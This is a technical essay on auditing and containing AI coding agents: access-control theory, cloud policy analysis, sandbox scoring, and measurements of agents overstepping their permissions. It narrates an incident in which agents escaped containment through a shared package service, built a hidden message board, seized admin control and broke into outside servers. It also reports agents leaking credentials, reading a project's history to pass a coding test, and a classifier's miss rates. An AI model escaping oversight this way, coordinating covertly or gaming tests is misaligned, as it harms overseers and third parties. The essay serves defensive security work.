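Developers can protect configuration files with a rule similar to W⊕X, under which the agent may not write anything that trusted software will execute. They cannot apply this rule to all of a coding agent's output, because the agent's job is to write programs for other people to run. Someone still has to review that code before running it outside the sandbox, or run it with permissions that limit the damage it can do.

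## Auditing what an agent can reach

If the security boundary includes every program that acts on an agent's output, somebody has to find those programs. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or contact, directly or through other components. The agent's own settings show only part of this reach, because it also depends on what the other components can do and who can change the permissions later. Research from the 1970s established in which cases an audit can determine who can make those later changes.

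### Why no general method exists

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied how an access matrix changes as people create and share files. They asked whether a particular right could ever leak, meaning appear in a cell that did not already contain it, given the current matrix and the rules for changing it. The system is safe for that right if no sequence of changes can leak it.

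In their model, every rule for changing the matrix is a short command. It checks that certain rights are present, then makes a fixed series of changes, such as adding a right or creating a file. One command lets a file's owner share it:

```
command SHARE(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
```

Harrison and colleagues proved that commands this simple can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a row in the matrix, and the symbol on it becomes a right. Another right marks the machine's current state. One command carries out each step of the machine, adding a row when the machine needs more tape. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every machine whether that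 happens, so none can determine safety for every protection system.

This does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to checking a programming language's grammar for ambiguity. No algorithm works for all grammars, but language designers keep to a restricted class that a program can check.

They found one such class for permissions, in which each command makes a single change. They proved a limit on the length of the shortest sequence of commands that could leak a permission, so a program could check for leaks by trying every sequence up to that length. Researchers at Purdue University later corrected a related proof, which had wrongly assumed that permissions in these systems only accumulate. The class is too restricted for most purposes, because even creating a file and giving it an owner takes two changes.

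If no new files or programs can be created, an algorithm can always decide safety, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially in the worst case. Capping the number of sub-agents therefore does not by itself make an agent's permissions practical to audit.

### Rules that make the question easy

Lipton and Snyder (1977) got a better answer in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* by using a fixed set of rules. Their take-grant model represents a system as a graph, with arrows showing who has which rights over what. Bishop sets out the model's four rules in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. A program with the "take" right over another can acquire any right the other has. A program with the "grant" right over another can give the other any of its own rights. Programs can also create new nodes and give up rights.

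In this model, deciding whether a right can spread takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even though programs may create new nodes without limit. A right can spread only if the starting graph contains certain kinds of path, so the algorithm looks for those paths instead of simulating sequences of changes.

Those paths can run against the arrows. Suppose agent A can read the payroll file and can take rights from agent B, while B has no rights over A. If the two cooperate, B can still get access to the file:

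1. B creates a folder, with take and grant rights over it.
2. A takes the grant right over the folder from B.
3. A grants the folder the right to read the payroll file. (In this model, even a folder can hold rights.)
4. B takes that right from the folder.

An auditor who followed the arrows out of B would have missed this. Information can also spread without any transfer of rights. One of Bishop's additional rules covers what Lampson called storage channels, such as a cache that two agents share.

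An organisation should therefore choose its rules for delegation between agents with the audit in mind. Bishop describes a class of systems where safety is decidable because a new program never has more rights than its creator and two types of program cannot create each other in a circle. DelegateGuard's shrinking grants meet the first condition, and CoSAI recommends that delegated authority never widen from one agent to the next. A simpler option is to prevent the agent's actions from changing any permissions during a run. The audit is then a search of a fixed graph, but fixed permissions do not suit an agent whose task changes partway through.

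Harrison and colleagues also advise leaving trusted people out of the test, because otherwise every system would count as unsafe, since an owner can always give a file away. An audit of agents can leave out the administrators for the same reason, but it should include the agents.

### A graph of one agent's reach

Suppose a coding agent works in a folder and installs software packages through an internal service. The service downloads packages from the internet and caches them, and a second agent's sandbox installs packages from the same cache.

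```
agent → workspace
agent → package service → internet
        package service → shared cache → second agent's sandbox
```

An arrow means that the first component can read, change or contact the second, or pass something to it. The agent's direct reach is two nodes, the workspace and the package service. If we follow the arrows until we reach no new nodes, we add the internet, the cache and the second sandbox, so the agent's transitive reach is five nodes.

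Replacing the service with a read-only mirror, a fixed collection of packages with no outbound access and no shared cache, reduces the agent's reach to two things, the workspace and the mirror. The agent can still install anything in the collection, but somebody has to add new packages from outside. This count assumes the second agent has its own copy of the mirror. If both agents used the same copy, an attacker who took over the mirror might alter the packages the second agent installs, unless something outside the mirror kept them read-only.

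The count of five includes arrows that the agent can use only in limited ways while the package service works properly. If the agent took over the service, those limits would no longer apply.

| Arrow | What the agent can do while the service works as intended | What it can do after taking over the service |
|---|---|---|
| Package service to internet | Cause the download of a public package | Contact any address that the service can |
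| Package service to shared cache | Cause a genuine copy to be stored | Store anything |
| Shared cache to second sandbox | Affect which packages are ready to install | Supply altered software |

An auditor who considered only intended functions would report that the agent cannot send data to a website of its choice. After its July 2026 incident, in which a package service provided a route to the internet, OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can exploit shared services that have other connections. Its new design accounts for the possibility that any single workload, service or machine has been compromised.

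An auditor can record the difference by giving each arrow a weight, 0 if its intended function is enough and 1 if somebody must first take over a component. The lowest total weight of any path from the agent to a node is then the minimum number of takeovers needed to reach it. In the original graph, free use of the internet requires one takeover. With the mirror, taking over the mirror isn't enough because it has no internet connection, so the attacker would also have to defeat the network controls.

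These counts treat all takeovers as equally hard and independent, which they may not be. Older research on military networks dealt with a similar problem. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives an algorithm for finding improper paths through computers that inspectors had approved one at a time. Suppose one computer is approved to hold top-secret and secret files, and another to hold secret and confidential ones. Once they are connected, somebody who defeats both can move a top-secret file down to the confidential level, even though neither computer was strong enough to be approved for that whole range.

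### Where the arrows come from

Nobody can draw a graph of a large organisation's systems from memory. Auditors can combine several methods, which work from different evidence.

| Method | What it works from | What it produces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy analysis | Written access rules | The requests that the rules allow | What a service does after accepting a request |
| Network analysis | Routes and firewall rules | The machines that can connect | Services that pass requests on |
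| Inventory | Tool settings and credential stores | The tools and credentials the agent has | Anything nobody recorded |
| Combination check | The inventory | Agents with a risky mix of abilities | Mixes spread over several agents |
| Blocked-path test | A list of forbidden actions | Whether each one fails today | Paths missing from the list |
| Planted credential | A fake key with an alarm | Evidence that somebody tried it | Real secrets that somebody read |
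| Usage log | Records of past requests | The access actually used | Access that nobody has used yet |

### Checking every possible request

Companies that run agents in the cloud use written access policies to control much of what the agents can do. Amazon Web Services (AWS) analyses its customers' policies with Zelkova, a tool that Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula with unknowns for the person or program making a request, the action and the resource. An SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare policies, then searches for a request that breaks a stated rule.

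Their example has two policies for a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. The solver can prove that

X ⇒ Y

which means that Y allows every request that X allows. The reverse is false, because Y also lets a complete stranger read the class roster. Whoever wrote Y may have been thinking only about students, and made the folder public by mistake.

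Some AWS customers had written their own checks, which searched policies for suspicious patterns such as a wildcard. Backes and colleagues point out that these checks can give wrong answers because they ignore how the statements in a policy combine. Testing every request individually is impractical because there are far too many. The problem Zelkova solves is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding safety in Harrison's systems without creation, but the policies people write are much easier to analyze than the worst case. Zelkova answered 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds.

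Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but what an agent can reach often depends on several. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program called Ace belongs to one company's account and requests photos from another's. The policy on the photos admits the first company's account without mentioning Ace, and the first company's policy lets Ace read the photos. AWS allows the request because the account can delegate its access to Ace. But an auditor who checked the policies separately would find that the photo policy does not admit Ace, and might report that Ace has no access.

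Barnett and colleagues built a tool that runs Zelkova a second time with the account in place of Ace. In simplified form, and provided no policy explicitly denies the request, its rule for requests between accounts is

allowed = own policy allows Ace ∧ (photo policy allows Ace ∨ photo policy allows the account)

They also tested their model against the software that makes AWS's real decisions and against the official documentation. They found unusual cases that led AWS to correct the documentation, so an auditor who had relied on it could have made mistakes.

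A solver also needs a definition of acceptable access, and few organisations have written one for their agents. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes an AWS service, IAM Access Analyzer, that first lists the access that exists and then has the customer identify which of it is intended. The recruiting company might never have thought to write a rule about payroll, but somebody there would probably notice payroll on a list of what the agent can read.

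### Networks, tools and credentials

*Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes et al.) describes Tiros, a tool that applies similar reasoning to network connections. Tiros translates a virtual network's configuration into logic and uses automated theorem provers to check it against requirements. One requirement might be that no machine in a sandbox has a route to the internet.

The coding agent would meet that requirement even with the original package service. Its connection ends at the service, which opens a separate connection to the internet, so no packet can travel from the agent to an outside website. The network analysis would show this correctly but miss the indirect path through the service. The auditor has to add an arrow for every service that forwards requests, such as a proxy, a message queue or a tool that fetches web pages.

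An inventory of an agent's tools helps find unexpected routes. For each tool, it should record which credential the tool uses, what that credential permits, who else has a copy, and who can write the text that the tool returns. People tend to describe a tool by its purpose, so they can miss what else it allows. Claude Cowork's link to Anthropic's API was there so that the product could run, but it also allowed uploads to strangers' accounts. Anthropic has found that more capable models are better at finding such routes, often getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. An inventory may therefore become less complete when a company switches to a more capable model, even if the tools stay the same.

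### Dangerous combinations

In 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it away. The recruiting agent has all three, because it handles applicants' details, reads strangers' CVs and sends email. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

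Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published later that year, turns a similar list into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so Meta's rule also covers an agent that is tricked into deleting a payroll file, even if it sends nothing out.

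These checks are popular partly because they need only a short inventory. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* observes that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the two-model design at the time of writing, and argues for limiting the damage with controls outside the model in the meantime. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. One that reads untrusted messages and can cancel interviews might cancel the wrong ones, even without access to private data. The rules also give little assurance about a model that goes wrong on its own.

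Checking each agent separately can also miss a combination of properties across the graph. Suppose the coding agent reads public web pages and has no private data, while the second agent holds customer records and can send email but reads nothing from outside. Each has at most two of Meta's properties, provided the coding agent can change only its own workspace. But text from a web page can reach the agent that holds the records through a shared cache. The auditor should therefore apply the rule to everything each agent can reach, including through memory saved in earlier sessions.

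### Testing the live system

Bishop calls a model safe if its rules cannot lead to a leak, and a system secure only if it correctly implements a safe model. Policy and network analysis mostly address safety, and testing can reveal where the implementation differs from the model.

CoSAI recommends a test before every run to confirm that the sandbox enforces its policy. A small program starts inside the sandbox with the agent's permissions and attempts a few forbidden actions, such as writing outside the workspace or connecting to an outside address, all of which should fail. The program should also try something permitted, such as installing an approved package, because a sandbox with a broken network would otherwise pass. Passing the test shows that the forbidden actions it tried are blocked, which is a much weaker claim than a solver's proof about every request under a policy. But the test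 covers the running software, including any mistakes in it.

The agent's own attempts at forbidden actions are also useful evidence. CoSAI advises alerting someone to them, keeping the records where the agent cannot change them, and comparing records across runs. One blocked connection may come from a mistyped address in a script. If fifty runs try the same blocked address, either the task needs access that nobody has granted or the agents are trying to escape containment.

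A canary credential is a fake password or access token that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The security team puts it somewhere the agent should not look, gives it no real access, and sets an alarm that goes off when anyone tries to use it. If every location has a different canary, the alarm also shows where the credential came from. If the alarm doesn't go off, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may never have found the canary, or may have read it and left it alone, perhaps because it looked fake. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires, among other means of detection, to its research systems.

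Usage logs show what an agent does with its permissions. AWS's Access Analyzer reports unused access so that administrators can remove it. If the recruiting agent has had access to the interviewers' calendars for six months without opening one, it probably doesn't need that access. But a permission needed only once a year would look unused for most of the year. Logs can also expose errors in the audit. If the agent has contacted a system that is unreachable in the graph, the graph is missing at least one arrow and may be missing others.

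### Scoring a sandbox

Vendors use the word "sandbox" for anything from a single restricted folder to a virtual machine. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026, tries to make their products comparable by scoring each on seven layers. Each score has two digits. The first, from 0 to 4, measures how hard the control is to bypass. A 1 means a program can ignore the control, a 3 means the kernel enforces it, and a 4 means the attack's target doesn't exist inside the sandbox. The second, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the control can distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones.

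The table gives its scores for E2B, which runs agents' code in micro virtual machines in the cloud, for Claude Code, and for nono, a sandbox for a developer's own computer. A dash means the product has no score for that layer.

| Layer | E2B | Claude Code | nono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Limits on processor, memory and disk | 4.2 | – | – |
| Files | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
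| Network | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Credentials | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Control of destructive actions | – | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Records of what happened | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

E2B scores near the top of the scale for separation from the host, but it gives the agent credentials it can read. The taxonomy's author considers a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials the most common arrangement, and says it gives a false sense of security. The taxonomy also links the layers to threats. It counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2 for strength, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder. E2B and Claude Code both fail this test because of credentials, and nono passes.

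No product does well on every layer, so the taxonomy's advice is to combine products and give the combination the highest score any of them gets at each layer. That score can be too high. For example, if one product keeps credentials behind a proxy but another gives the agent the same credentials directly, the agent can bypass the proxy. The combination should get the lower score unless the stronger control also closes the paths that the weaker one leaves open.

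The scale also rates kinds of mechanism more than particular products. A micro virtual machine scores a 4, yet Andronchik and Lokhmakov found large differences in exposure between products of that kind. A score also covers only the sandbox, not the services connected to it. The coding agent's sandbox would probably get the same network score with the original package service as with the mirror, since its allowlist has one entry either way, but its reach would be five in one case and two in the other.

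A writer in TechRadar who likes the taxonomy reports that nearly all its scores come from reading documentation instead of testing products, although the taxonomy includes a program for testing them. He adds that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as shutting agents down or replacing stolen credentials, and that the layer for records doesn't cover how quickly a person hears about a problem. The taxonomy is a first version, still open for community review, and for now it works better as a list of questions to ask a vendor than as a measurement.

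### Why an audit expires

Suppose an audit finds that the coding agent, with its mirror, can reach two nodes. A month later, an engineer connects the mirror to the internet to keep its packages up to date and adds a shared cache to save time. The agent can then reach five nodes again, though nobody has changed its settings or its sandbox. Its reach can also grow when a remote tool gains a function or an administrator replaces an expired credential with a broader one. Even if nothing in the system changes, somebody may discover a flaw in the package service that makes an arrow that depended on a difficult takeover easy to use.

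An audit's conclusions last longer if the organisation turns them into invariants, statements that must stay true whatever else changes. For example, an invariant might say that the sandbox has no path to the internet, even through a compromised service. Software can check the configuration against the invariant before each change takes effect, which fast policy analysis makes practical. It can also test the live system on a schedule. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time and the test always detects it, the fault remains for an average of six months with yearly tests and half an hour with hourly tests.

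OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to regularly test the security of its research systems, and automated probes that check whether controls work as intended. It also plans to move towards having its own agents attack continuously, which might find paths that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI has not yet reported how much these methods catch.

A routine test from inside the agent's sandbox cannot show what would happen if the package mirror were taken over. Testers can find out by running the same test from the mirror, which doesn't require a flaw in it. They start a program there with the mirror's permissions and check that it cannot contact the internet, write to another agent's sandbox or change the mirror's network rules. In the example, this test would have failed on the day the engineer connected the mirror to the internet.

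## Harm an agent can do with permitted actions

An audit might find that the recruiting agent can reach only the applications folder, the interview calendar and an email account, as the company intended. The agent can still reject the best candidate, cancel every interview or invite the wrong person, because the job requires the access that these actions use. Isolation limits which actions are possible, but no sandbox setting determines which of those actions the model takes.

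### Two programs with the same permissions

An ordinary scheduling program with the same calendar access would have permission to cancel every interview, but its code might cancel one only when a candidate clicks a link. The code restricts the program much more than its permissions do.

An agent has no such code between its permissions and its actions. Its next action depends on the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), everything in the context window, and sampling, the partly random choice of each token. It often also depends on an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Removing the randomness would not make the agent as predictable as the scheduling program. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, a model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still attempt a prohibited action when an attacker changes the input.

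### Ten tools and twenty steps

Suppose an agent can use any of ten permitted tools at each step of a twenty-step run. There are then 10²⁰ possible sequences of tools, and trying them all at a million per second would take about three million years. If each tool accepted 100 different arguments, there would be 1,000 choices per step and 10⁶⁰ sequences.

Agents and conventional programs both have too many possible runs to test one by one. An engineer can read a conventional program's code and show that a whole class of inputs leads to the same result, but nobody can yet do this with a model's weights, so tests of an agent are only samples. If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without doing harm, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful runs is below about 1 in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 runs would be about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). This bound applies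 to the same model on similar tasks, but not when an attacker picks the inputs.

Proving something about the permitted actions themselves is easier. Suppose an engineer proves, for each of the ten tools, that no call to it can change the payroll file. Then no sequence of calls can change the file, however long it is, which 10²⁰ tests could not establish. This method works only if each step can be judged alone, so preventing a leak that takes two steps, reading and then sending, also requires flow labels. Nor can the method rule out a harmful use of a step that the job requires, such as cancelling an interview.

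*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also notes an advantage over retraining: narrowing the set of permitted actions leaves every previously forbidden action forbidden, as long as the rules keep the same meaning and are enforced the same way. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, since it may fix one kind of mistake and introduce another.

### How much conduct varies

Researchers have begun to measure how agents handle harmless requests when no attacker is involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls an agent overeager if it takes actions that the user didn't authorise and the task didn't require. The paper treats this as an authorisation problem because users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it.

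*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, summarises a benchmark of this behaviour with 500 scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs across four agent products and six models. Claude Code was overeager in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when the prompt did not. The survey suggests that the agent was following the stated limits rather than inferring them from the task. If so, tests that state the limits will make an agent look safer than it is when users don't state them.

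*SNARE* (2026) generated scenarios from 24 types of overeager behaviour and ran them on combinations of agent products and models. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.51% of runs. In one data-migration task, all four combinations shown leaked production credentials, which give access to a live system.

Anthropic has measured whether a model with a way out of its sandbox will use it. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) report that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of scenarios built to tempt them. Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced this rate by up to 96%. A reduction of that size would lower a rate of one third to about 1.3%.

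These rates come from scenarios chosen to provoke the behaviour, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. They are better evidence that a few sentences in the prompt can greatly change what an agent does with the same access.

### An instruction from a deceived employee

In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a colleague's ordinary request to run something and contained a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

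Anthropic's defences in the model work largely by comparing an agent's actions with what the user wants, and they were designed on the assumption that whatever users type reflects their own intentions. Here, the employee was the user and typed the instruction without knowing what the prompt contained, so the defences had nothing to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

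Two limits in the environment would have worked regardless of anyone's intent. A network rule could have blocked the connection to the outside address, and a file rule could have prevented Claude from reading the credentials. The file rule is easy to overlook because Claude Code's sandbox allows most reads by default.

Anthropic has since added a rule of this kind to the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule removes the need to judge intent, but a model still has to recognise that an action would send secrets out, so the rule is less dependable than a blocked connection.

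The network and file rules would have stopped the theft because it had to cross a boundary. If the pasted prompt had instead told Claude to delete the employee's work in the project folder, both rules would have allowed the deletion.

### Reviewing actions for overreach

Auto mode is meant to prevent the harm an agent can do with permitted actions. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Both agents were trying to help and used access they already had.

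The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain a prompt injection. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders it.

The 83% figure comes from testing both stages together on 52 overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic. The two stages missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the two stages together. Anthropic therefore accepted a higher miss rate so that the system would block far fewer harmless actions.

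In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning to tidy a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Later tests gave very different catch rates. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

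Vaguer requests seem to be much harder. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 versions of four routine jobs, such as cleaning up old branches. The versions differed in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81%. Judging by the reported rates, 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier, because auto mode approves some kinds of action, including edits within the project, without consulting it. A language model labelled the actions as risky or harmless, with checks by people, and another judge might have labelled some differently. The test also covered only a small collection of actions, so a company should not expect the same rate on its own work.

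Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic published the comparison to support making auto mode the default.

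### A new model in the same sandbox

When a company replaces the model in an agent, the risk may change even if the permissions, the sandbox and the audit's graph stay the same, because the new model may choose differently at any of the twenty steps. The 3,000 clean test runs of the old model provide little evidence about the new one.

It is hard to predict whether models will do more or less of this harm as they become more capable. More capable models make fewer obvious errors, according to Anthropic, but their skill at finding unexpected ways to complete a task can offset this. Some Claude models have looked through a project's history to find the answers to a coding test. Reading the history may well have been permitted, but whoever set the test had assumed the model would solve the problems from the current files.

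Updating the model may also make an agent safer, even if the company changes no settings. In scenarios where models could leave their sandbox, O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent models went on to misaligned behaviour far less often than earlier ones. The company would have to test again to find out whether its own agent had become safer. It could give the new model read-only access until those tests are finished, but this would delay any improvement it hoped to get from the update.

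### Why a policy cannot simply forbid harm

A rule against harmful actions, or against sharing sensitive data, would cover all these cases if a reference monitor could apply it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that enforceable policies normally rely on a formal language with exact meanings and a fixed list of actions for the rules to refer to. A phone's operating system has both, but an agent combines tools as it goes, follows arbitrary web links and can produce sequences of any length, so no list covers everything it might do.

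A harder problem is that the meaning of words like "harmful" and "sensitive" depends on context in a way that formal policy languages cannot express. Ordinary code can check whether an email is going to an address outside the company, but not whether it would embarrass a candidate, because the same sentence might be kind to one person and humiliating to another.

Harm from permitted actions is harder to catch when the check runs in the kernel, which can identify the file a program opens but not what the file means to the people who use it. A human reviewer would know what it means, but a rule can use that knowledge only after someone has turned it into a label or a list.

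Software can look up some of the context as facts. Anthropic observes that sending code to a shared store may be routine if the store is private, or a leak if it is public. Auto mode now checks whether the store is private or public before the code goes out. Each such fact makes the rules match the intention a little better. The model, or a second model checking it, must still judge the rest.

### Narrower tasks and reversible actions

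Giving an agent fewer tools and shorter tasks is the most dependable response. An agent that uses one of three tools at each of five steps has 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences, few enough for a person to review. Anthropic gives the example of a database agent, which a company can deploy much more widely if the agent can only read records than if it can change live ones. The read-only agent can draft a change for a person to make. However, it cannot finish the job alone or handle unforeseen problems, and companies often want an agent for those abilities.

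When an agent must change things, the company can favour reversible changes. Claude Cowork has an option to block deletions in a shared folder, which protects against lost files, but undoing bad edits also requires saved copies of the old versions. When Anthropic graded harm in real sessions, it used a scale on which a reversible change to a scratch file was 0, deleting rows from a live database was 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company was 10.

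Backups use storage, and an agent that cannot delete anything cannot clear out unneeded data. Some actions also cannot be undone. A company can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so that someone can cancel them, but it cannot reverse the disclosure once a stranger has read a password. Even a reversible mistake stays in place until someone notices it. If the recruiting agent gives a good candidate a low score, the recruiter can correct the score at any time but may never have a reason to look at it.

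### Limits on rate and amount

A limit on how much an agent may do restricts the damage without anyone having to judge its intentions. If an agent can take at most r actions a day, each doing harm of at most h, and somebody notices a problem within t days, then

total harm ≤ r × t × h

If a recruiting agent can send no more than 20 emails a day and someone checks its work daily, a confused agent can send at most 20 bad emails before someone stops it. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier caught it, and a rule against stopping more than ten jobs at once would also have blocked any attempt to do this in one command. The same rule would obstruct an engineer who wanted to shut them all down, just as the email limit would delay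 a company that had 50 candidates to invite.

Such limits help little when a single action can cause serious harm. One email can carry a whole table of applicants' details, so the company also needs to limit the size of each email. But a password is only a few characters long, so any size limit that allows useful emails would also let a password through.

In auto mode, Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. This limits how many chances the classifier has to make a mistake. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that kept trying would succeed before its third block about 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). A lower limit would reduce that probability but interrupt more harmless work.

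### Approval and training

A company can also require a person to approve consequential steps, but this works badly if the requests are so frequent that people stop reading them. Anthropic's figures suggest that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many probably rejected a plan because they wanted the work done differently, not because it was dangerous, but they must at least have read it.

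Users would probably use their attention better by approving a plan once, and then only the irreversible steps, than by approving every command. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. An agent that must wait for this review cannot finish such work overnight, and the reviewer has to understand the change well enough to judge whether to refuse it.

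Training remains useful for choices that no rule covers. Anthropic argues that secure infrastructure will only be one of several necessary layers, and that Claude should behave well when the others fail. It learned this partly from its own mistakes. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic admits that before the incidents it reported in July 2026, it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. It says it should have had other layers too, including explicit boundaries in the prompt.

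Written boundaries take little effort to add, and the results on overeager agents and tempting sandboxes suggest that they work well when the model follows them. But someone has to think of them in advance, and a model that applies them too strictly will stop to ask about harmless steps. A reasonable setup for the recruiting agent would rely on training and written rules for scoring CVs, have a person check a sample of the rejected candidates, and let the agent send invitations only from an approved list and within a daily limit.

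## How isolation has failed against capable models

An agent can make mistakes within its permissions, such as canceling the wrong interview. A capable model may also attack the boundary itself by finding a weakness in the sandbox or a connected service. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Harvard computer scientist James Mickens recalls that some people still dismissed this as science fiction in 2025. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to.

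### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, which proves that it got in. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in, but a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents was much more active. Both ran without some of the usual safeguards because OpenAI wanted to find the limit of their abilities.

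The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through an OpenAI-hosted package service that could connect to the internet to fetch packages. Agents used this service to get online and to exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

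OpenAI also let in investigators working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Together they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures are approximate because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and read the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts mostly with the help of AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

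The earliest known sign dates from 20 April, when an agent stored a file in the package service. The table shows what followed.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
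| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | An alert went off on 27 June; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | An alert on 5 July led staff to discover the takeover, and they rebuilt the service |
| 7–8 July | Got online again and started a new message board | Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
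| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led staff to stop the runs; the next day they linked them to the break-in |

Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI announced its own involvement on 21 July.

### Assumption: the package service would only fetch packages

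On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet. The agent then got out through the package service, which had wider network access than the agents and could make connections on their behalf.

The service was a confused deputy. OpenAI had given it internet access for one purpose and relied on its software to refuse every other use. That software was a large commercial product with flaws unknown to its maker. OpenAI blocked the known routes when it rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July, but agents were online again within two days.

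In a graph of the agents' reach, the internet would have been one takeover away.

### Assumption: agents in separate sandboxes would work separately

OpenAI meant each agent to do its task alone, but all the agents used the same package service, which had storage they could write to. Wijk and colleagues point out that the permissions needed to install packages were enough to set up a message board there, and that the service was apparently never designed to keep its users' activity separate.

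Many runs also shared a single credential for the service. Agents used it to build the first message board in May and as a starting point for taking control of the service in June. OpenAI removed the credential from new runs after the outage, but agents could still write to some of the rebuilt service's storage without it.

The message board let agents do things that none of them had managed alone. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked spoiling their own task by running experiments to get information for the others.

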